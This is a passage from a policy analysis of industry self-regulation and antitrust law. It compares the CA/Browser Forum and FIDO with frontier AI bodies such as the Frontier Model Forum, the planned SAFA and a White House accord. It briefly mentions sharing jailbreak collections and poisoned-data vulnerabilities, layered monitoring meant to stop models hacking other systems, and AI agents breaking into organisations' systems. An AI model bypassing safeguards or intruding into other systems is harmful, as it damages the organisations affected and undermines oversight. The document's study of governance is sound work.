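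4. If the proposer keeps the text as it was, members discuss it and vote again, and this second result is final. If the proposer changes the text, the ballot starts from the beginning.

A company that misses the deadline for declaring a patent must license it for free, so it can't wait until everyone depends on the rule and then charge for it. Members can still adopt a rule in the second vote knowing that it will cost them money, so the procedure mainly ensures that they learn about the cost before they vote.

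It also gives a single company a way to delay a ballot it has lost. To file the notice, the company needs only a patent that it reasonably believes may be essential. Even if the advisory group dismisses the concern, the second discussion and vote add at least 14 days to the usual minimum of 44, plus the time the group takes. The company would have to make its claim in public, which probably discourages weak claims.

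FIDO's participants must file any patent exclusions before the board's final vote, so an exclusion notice can't overturn the result. A company that excludes a patent may stay in the working group. FIDO's patent advisory group has much the same options as the Forum's, but the board must approve the drastic ones, such as closing the working group or withdrawing a standard.

Neither promise binds a company that stays out of the working groups. Such a company could let others write a standard, wait until it is widely used and then ask for royalties. FIDO may ask anyone it suspects of knowing about an essential patent to disclose it. But its agreement doesn't require members to search for patents, and FIDO has no contract with outsiders. If an essential patent surfaces late, FIDO may have to redesign the standard, pay or fight the claim in court.

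### What happened in an industry without penalties

The best-known test of whether firms follow a shared code without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

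A trade association takes some risk when it imposes a code on its members because, as Jennifer Nash points out, firms can enjoy much of the benefit of its lobbying without joining. In her account, associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe or did not trust to control themselves.

All members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. Each company set its own goals and sent in a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so.

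King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

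The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, which is consistent with Olson's argument. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms. Some may have joined for help, and others to look as responsible as cleaner companies.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction while doing no better than non-members. Only the non-members began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led to more outside pressure on the firms that did not join.

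The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This test had little data to draw on, because it depends on firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them seem to pollute more. The study did not measure accidents, which some of the codes aimed to reduce.

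*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to the study by saying it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his research with a direct role in helping the overall programme achieve its promise. The changes show that the industry accepted some of the criticism, but they are not evidence that pollution fell faster.

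Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, drew on further studies of the programme and still counted free riding among the main challenges. He added that a code can also fail if poor performers join to improve their image or if members stop trying once they are in. King found that more effective programmes tend to be backed by pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, to use impartial checks, often by third parties, and to give members a forum for negotiating new rules.

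The Forum's system has all three. Root programs supply the pressure, auditors and public logs supply much of the checking, and ballots let members change the rules. King and Lenox thought that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who can see what a firm does and gain nothing from punishing it. Mozilla fits this description better than Google, which has its own CA. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry, where a self-regulating institute reportedly did much better. The institute had fewer firms to supervise and was backed by a federal regulator, a role that browser makers play for CAs.

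FIDO's Passkey Pledge has no fixed targets and no penalties, so it looks more like the original Responsible Care. King and Lenox's results give reason to expect little from the pledge by itself, though a website can hide less than a polluter could, since anyone can see whether the site offers passkeys. To find out whether the pledge works, FIDO would need login figures from companies that did not sign as well as from those that did. King and Lenox could make that comparison only because the law required both groups of chemical firms to report.

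## Staying within competition law

The CAs in the Forum compete for the same customers, yet they have agreed that from March 2029 none will sell a website certificate that lasts longer than 47 days. In most industries, rivals who jointly withdrew a product that some customers still wanted could expect to be sued. Such an agreement is generally legal if it gives buyers a better product, but not if it mainly spares the members from competing. AI developers faced the same problem in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic proposed that they slow down together.

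### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a firm that acts alone cannot breach it, although Section 2 limits what a firm with monopoly power may do.

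Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between rivals outright, or "per se". The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made such an agreement, and they cannot defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps:

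1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by improving the product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, usually at the first step, so the court's choice of test matters a lot. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses plus legal fees, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. Cautious companies therefore avoid some agreements they could probably defend.

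### Five cases about private standards

The most important case for security rules is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because the defendant argued that its rule protected the public. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until the client had chosen one of them. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that could kill people. The Supreme Court struck down the rule without deciding whether this was true. It held that a defendant may argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public.

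A standards body can usually argue instead that its rules improve the product, and a court can weigh that claim. Because one careless CA endangers every website, a shared minimum makes all certificates more valuable to their buyers. The Court also left room for professions to adopt ethical rules that regulate competition without suppressing it.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a burner maker sued after the American Gas Association twice refused its product a seal of approval. The association tested gas burners, and its members included both gas utilities and burner makers. Radiant said its burner was at least as safe as the approved ones. According to the complaint, the tests were not objective, Radiant's competitors influenced them, and the utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding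 that a joint refusal to supply gas, if proved, was illegal per se. Such a refusal would harm Radiant more than an unfair test alone, because customers could not use its burners without gas.

Later the Court became less willing to condemn exclusion outright. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the yearly profits. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se. For the per se rule to apply, Pacific would generally have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors could not do without.

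The other two cases involve companies that misused a process that looked fair. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small firm had developed a new safety device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the relevant code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about this type of device, and the chairman drafted the reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the Court held it liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

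*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's model electrical code, which many state and local governments turn into law. The association was about to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit paid for 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, to join the association and vote against the plan. It failed by 394 votes to 390. Although the steel companies had followed the association's rules, a jury found them liable.

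They argued on appeal that antitrust law does not punish people for lobbying a government. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because they had lobbied a private body, whose members had their own money at stake. It added that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out biased members.

### Limited protection by statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to competitors who do research together. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge projects covered by the act under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount.

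The act does not protect exchanges of price or cost information that the project does not need. It also generally excludes promises to limit a member's research outside the project. AI developers could therefore use the act for a joint safety laboratory, but probably not for a promise to slow down their own research.

In 2004, Congress extended these protections to organisations that write voluntary standards, if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Forum would have some trouble qualifying because website owners have no vote. FIDO would too, because only its board can approve a standard. The act also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it. This would be of little use to the Forum, because it has no money of its own and a plaintiff would presumably sue its members instead.

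### A floor and a ceiling

A shared rule can set a floor, which stops members from doing worse than an agreed level, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing better. Two cases about cars show that a ceiling is much riskier under competition law.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four main American carmakers, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared their patents free of charge, but they also allegedly agreed that none would install a new device before the others did. Under such an agreement, no company could win customers by selling a cleaner car, or embarrass its rivals by showing regulators that one was possible. The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay new devices and left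 each company to choose its own dates.

The European Commission reached a similar result in 2021, this time with fines. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

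The Commission objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. It told them they could lawfully standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, set quality standards for the liquid and develop dosing software together. These agreements helped the system work and still allowed any company to build a cleaner car.

The maximum certificate lifetime sets a minimum level of security, because a CA that wants to be more secure can issue certificates that last only a week. The carmakers, by contrast, had agreed not to use the best technology they had.

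A minimum standard can still restrict competition, since it removes cheaper or more convenient products from the market. A hospital with old equipment, for example, might reasonably prefer a certificate that lasts a year. The members need evidence that the rule makes certificates more trustworthy and that a milder rule would not do almost as well. Under the rule of reason, the modest gain from cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 would matter, as would the lack of good cost figures in the 2025 debate.

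The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors use much the same distinction. Under them, a standard normally raises no concern if:

- any competitor can take part in writing it;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- outsiders can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Under a separate chapter on environmental and social standards, members must also remain free to go further than the standard requires. The chapter treats an agreement to do no better than the legal minimum as a serious restriction.

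FIDO's specifications fit the four conditions fairly well, because companies can ignore them and participants license their essential patents for free. The Baseline Requirements fit less well, because CAs have to follow them for browsers to keep trusting their certificates. They could still be lawful in Europe, but the Forum's members would have to defend them on their merits.

### How the two consortia limit the risk

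At every face-to-face meeting of the CA/Browser Forum, someone first reads out a statement that many of the companies in the room compete with one another. The participants agree not to discuss or exchange information on five subjects:

1. prices and other terms of sale;
2. costs and profit margins;
3. pending or planned services;
4. customers, business plans or marketing plans;
5. the division of customers, territories or products.

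Conference calls start with a shorter reminder. The bylaws also forbid members from using the Forum to promote their own products or to hold back other members' products.

The statement would not protect an otherwise illegal agreement. It is useful mostly because it gives anyone in the room an easy reason to stop a conversation that is going wrong. It is hard to follow completely, because members need some idea of how ready their customers are to set a sensible deadline. DigiCert, for example, explained its vote in 2017 by saying that its customers were not ready. HARICA's suggestion that all CAs survey their customers with the same questions would have come even closer to the fourth subject. The Forum could reduce the risk by having an outsider collect the answers and publish only the totals.

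The Forum's public mailing list also helps members comply, because customers and enforcers can read their arguments, which makes it hard to strike a secret deal there. Publicity is not a complete defence, however, since competitors can coordinate through public announcements.

Open membership reduces the risk of a case like *Radiant Burners*. Any audited, active CA can join the Forum, and one that stays out can still apply to the root programs, so it does not need membership to compete. Packing a meeting, as the steel companies did, would also be hard because affiliates have no vote. FIDO's higher certification fees for non-members are probably defensible as long as the tests are the same for everyone.

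The power to distrust a CA carries more risk, which depends heavily on whether browser makers act alone. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company without a plan to create or maintain a monopoly may generally choose whom it deals with. When Google removes a CA from Chrome's root store on its own judgement, there is no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. The same applies to Apple's 398-day rule, as long as Apple decided on it alone.

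Suppose instead that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla agreed at a Forum meeting to distrust a CA on the same day. Together they control nearly all access to web users, which a CA needs to stay in business. This is close to the situation in which *Northwest* still allows a court to condemn an exclusion outright. The browser makers would have to argue that they were protecting users, and after *Professional Engineers* they could not be sure that a court would consider that argument.

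Rival firms may still reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct is not enough to bring a Section 1 case if the companies could just as well have acted independently. The four root programs' quick blocks on eMudhra's weak intermediates could just as well have been independent, because all four programs could see the same broken keys. Their later penalties differed, as one would expect if they decided separately.

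Google also runs a CA, so even when it acts alone, a rival CA that Chrome removed could accuse it under Section 2, or the equivalent European rule, of abusing its power.

### Four agreements AI developers might make

The same cases give a rough idea of which agreements AI developers could safely make. The table goes from the safest to the riskiest:

| Agreement | Closest precedent | What would make it riskier |
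|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on threats | The US agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Adding prices, product plans or release dates |
| A common minimum test | The Baseline Requirements | Forbidding stricter tests or fixing a shared release date |
| Certification that excludes outsiders | *Radiant Burners*, *Northwest*, *Allied Tube* | Suppliers or customers jointly refusing uncertified products |
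| An agreed slowdown | *Professional Engineers* and the two car cases | The agreement is itself the problem |

In their 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq contrasts such information, such as a malware signature, with data on prices, output or strategy. Sharing reports of misuse and weaknesses in AI models could carry little antitrust risk for similar reasons. A developer that finds criminals using its model to write malware can describe their methods to rivals without revealing when its next model will be ready. It should be more careful about describing what an unreleased model can do in order to explain a danger.

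A common minimum test is also fairly safe legally if each developer runs it, remains free to use a harder one and decides for itself what to do about the result. A rule that forbids release until a model passes is legally riskier because it can delay a product. But a developer that does the safety work faster can release its model sooner, so developers still compete, partly on safety. A fixed waiting period would remove the incentive to do that work faster.

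Certification creates a competition-law risk when outsiders need it and cannot get it. If the largest developers ran a certification body and the main cloud companies agreed to host only certified models, a small developer that failed an unfair test would be in much the same position as Radiant Burners was without gas. The body could reduce that risk by publishing its criteria, using independent testers, giving written reasons for a refusal, and allowing an appeal. These safeguards would matter more for this body than they did for the office-supply cooperative, because an excluded firm could lose its whole market.

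Rivals that agreed to a slowdown would be limiting how fast they improve their products. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat this as an output restriction, and that even a compelling safety argument would then be unlikely to succeed as a defence. They think a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable.

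AI developers that agreed to slow their releases would have some arguments for the rule of reason. Courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, and a slower release might give customers a more reliable model. But most of the case for a slowdown is about preventing harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of an AI-driven attack on the internet. That benefit may be large, but it is not a benefit to competition, so under *Professional Engineers* a court might have to ignore the main reason for the agreement.

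### The request for a waiver

The dispute began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators lasting access to their internal systems, which each company can do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Third, governments would extend this coordination to other countries. The second step carries most of the antitrust risk. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could cover the computing power used in training, how training runs are structured, and the use of AI to improve AI.

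Amodei acknowledged the problem, writing that the US government need not join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to limit training. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

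Competition officials, past and present, were mostly sceptical, though for different reasons:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspected a plan to keep out new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he stressed that this was his personal view. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time.
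- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and make no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety.
- Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, also thought existing law sufficient. He offered a meeting to any leading AI developer with a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

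Some of the AI companies did not think they needed a waiver either. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without one, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. Aidan Gomez of the smaller AI company Cohere objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

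The critics are largely right about conversations, since developers can already share threat data and compare safety tests if they leave out their commercial plans. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. But this does not answer the stronger form of Amodei's proposal, because if each company keeps racing for fear of losing customers to the others, being allowed to discuss the danger will not slow any of them down.

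One way around this is for Congress or a regulator to set limits that bind every developer, so that the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry would still apply if the limits were badly written, but at least a public body would set them.

The other is an existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors when it finds a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Using it to slow down AI would be much more ambitious, and would need an administration that takes the danger seriously. Tom's Hardware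 reports that President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

### Guidelines that no longer exist

The argument is harder to settle because the US agencies have no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew the last ones, issued in 2000, saying that these no longer reflected the case law and relied on outdated methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

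The old guidelines would have given leading AI developers only limited protection. Under one safety zone, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The largest AI companies would surely exceed that together. A second safety zone covered joint research if at least three comparable independent research efforts remained outside it. A pact among a few developers might have met that condition, but one among nearly all of them would not have. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

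New guidelines could still help with the cases in the middle of the table above, especially if the agencies gave examples of acceptable safety tests and certification schemes. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. However, guidelines and letters do not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive, but an agency cannot create a new exemption from the statute. A waiver from the agencies alone would therefore not give Amodei full protection from lawsuits, if he wanted that.

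### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, calls the case *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached most of their agreement in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in support. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint traces the coordination to a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure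 not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will get less for their money if progress is "slower than competition would otherwise produce". They object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", reasoning that is very close to the argument the engineers lost in 1978. They do not object to a company that slows down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies that ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

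The plaintiffs' legal argument is serious, but the facts they allege look thin. Under *Twombly*, they must make an actual agreement plausible, and executives who publicly praise a proposal have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. The companies can also argue that the July statement was an appeal to governments, which antitrust law generally protects. The plaintiffs would find it hard to show that a subscriber lost money within six days of an essay, although they could seek an order against future harm without showing a past loss.

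The talks that Lehane described could matter more than the essay. If the case survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Notes about malware and test methods would help the companies, but any about when each company planned to train or release its next model would help the plaintiffs, even if everyone in the talks was sincerely worried about safety.

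By mid-November, neither side had clearly won the argument over a waiver. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, mentions the suit only as a new case. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies need an exemption. Most said no but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted, because of *Professional Engineers*, that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition. A third suggested that a standard-setting organisation might be able to address the safety concerns under current law.

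## Applying the two models to frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models already share security information through the Frontier Model Forum. In September 2026, three of its members were reportedly planning a second body that would set rules and accredit auditors. Both bodies could borrow much from the CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance. However, browser makers can shut a certificate authority out of the market, and no company has similar power over AI developers.

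### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In *Our purpose*, the founders called the FMF "one vehicle" for joint work on AI safety and promised an advisory board to guide its strategy. The FMF is a non-profit, presumably funded by its members, that publishes briefs on safety practice and occasional updates on its own work.

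Its main achievement so far is an agreement to share security information, which all its members signed in March 2025. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year on the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
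- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive from one another only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection and safety tests. A developer could therefore train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival had found, but could not use the rival's information to build a better coding product.

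The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the material to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, where the answer could help either a scientist or an attacker. The May brief says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples or numbers. Outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or one or two supply nearly all the material. The FMF has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could, without helping attackers, publish the number of reports each member sent.

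Members reportedly also used the FMF in 2026 to compare evidence of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Distillation is partly a security problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But a developer also loses money when someone copies its model, so it would want to stop distillation even if it cared nothing about safety. Cooperation against distillation is therefore weak evidence that these companies would accept a rule that costs them money.

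The FMF plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Because sharing is voluntary, a member presumably breaks no rule by keeping a discovery to itself.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned second body would have rules that companies could break. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The report relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

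The model is FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led body of this kind on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The companies first wanted the government to take part. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

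That last detail comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller summary of The Information's report. It lists four functions:

1. support tests by third parties before developers release a model;
2. set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
4. set the qualifications for independent auditors.

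The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add their own tests. The scope was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks for determining which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) would probably not be included in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

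The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the AI testing organisation METR, though the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

A news aggregator reported in October that SAFA had launched. As of early December, none of the three companies had confirmed this.

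The comparison with FINRA is weak in the most important respect, legal authority. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on how its founders designed it. The founders have since dropped government oversight, without which FINRA's model is much weaker.

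### What the White House accord leaves unenforced

Five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
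2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. CAs also pay their own auditors, but those auditors must follow published criteria.

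The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for their commitments. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. These dates make it easier to see which companies have kept their commitments. But SAFA, which would decide who qualifies as an auditor, may not start until 2027, so each company will probably agree on a method with its own auditor in the first round. A later common standard will then have to replace several different methods.

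The government may still go further. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that it was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying "we're not just going to sit around and wait".

### The two AI bodies compared with the two consortia

| Task | CA/Browser Forum | FIDO Alliance | FMF | SAFA as planned |
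|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | CAs and browser makers, in separate counts | Board-level members, on the final text | Six developers, which all signed the 2025 agreement | Undecided |
| How a rule passes | Two thirds of the CAs and more than half of the browser makers that vote | Two working-group votes, then 66% of the whole board | Members agree among themselves | Not reported |
| Who can punish | Each root program | Nobody, though FIDO can refuse certification | Nobody | Not set out |
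| Who pays | Members, mostly in staff time | Members and vendors, through dues and fees | Members, presumably | Not reported |
| Who stays outside | Website owners, who have no vote | Most websites, which can use the standard anyway | Other developers, such as SpaceXAI and Mistral | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first |

SAFA could copy the Forum's public ballots and fixed timetable with little trouble, because it can publish the text of a rule while keeping working jailbreaks secret. Public votes would show which developers opposed a safety rule, and those developers would then have to explain their votes to customers and governments.

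The separate counts would be harder to copy, because some AI companies both make models and rely on them. Google does both and also rents out computing power. The Forum makes such a company choose one class. But if Google, Amazon and Microsoft all joined SAFA as cloud providers, the group meant to keep developers in check would consist largely of developers. A better second class would be organisations that use AI models but do not build them, such as banks and hospitals. They would also have reason to push for prompt incident reports, since AI agents can damage their systems.

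SAFA should probably fund its work through member dues, as FIDO does. If members contributed mainly staff time, as in the Forum, the largest AI developers would probably dominate the drafting. Dues that rise with a company's size could pay for neutral staff to draft the rules.

FIDO also offers a good model for testing, because one certificate can satisfy many customers. OpenAI is supporting similar work through the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check, which should produce "more reusable evidence". A small developer could then complete one assessment instead of a separate questionnaire for every large customer.

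The FMF and SAFA would be useful for different problems. Sharing reports of jailbreaks resembles the total-effort case from the discussion of free riding, because each additional report can help everyone. Agents that break into other organisations' systems are closer to the weakest-member case, because one careless developer can cause damage anywhere, even if careful developers voluntarily share more.

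The lack of a group that includes all the leading developers is therefore a serious gap. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are involved in all three of the FMF, SAFA and the accord. SpaceXAI signed the accord but isn't in the FMF, while Microsoft and Amazon are in the FMF but didn't sign the accord. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere were among ten companies that signed a "Paris call" on safety and security, which includes independent testing and early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was not clear how anyone would enforce the call.

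### Who could play the browser's part

Browser makers are effective gatekeepers because a CA cannot sell website certificates without them, a replacement CA is usually easy to find, and Chrome can block a certificate worldwide within hours. AI developers depend on several kinds of organisation, but none has all of these advantages.

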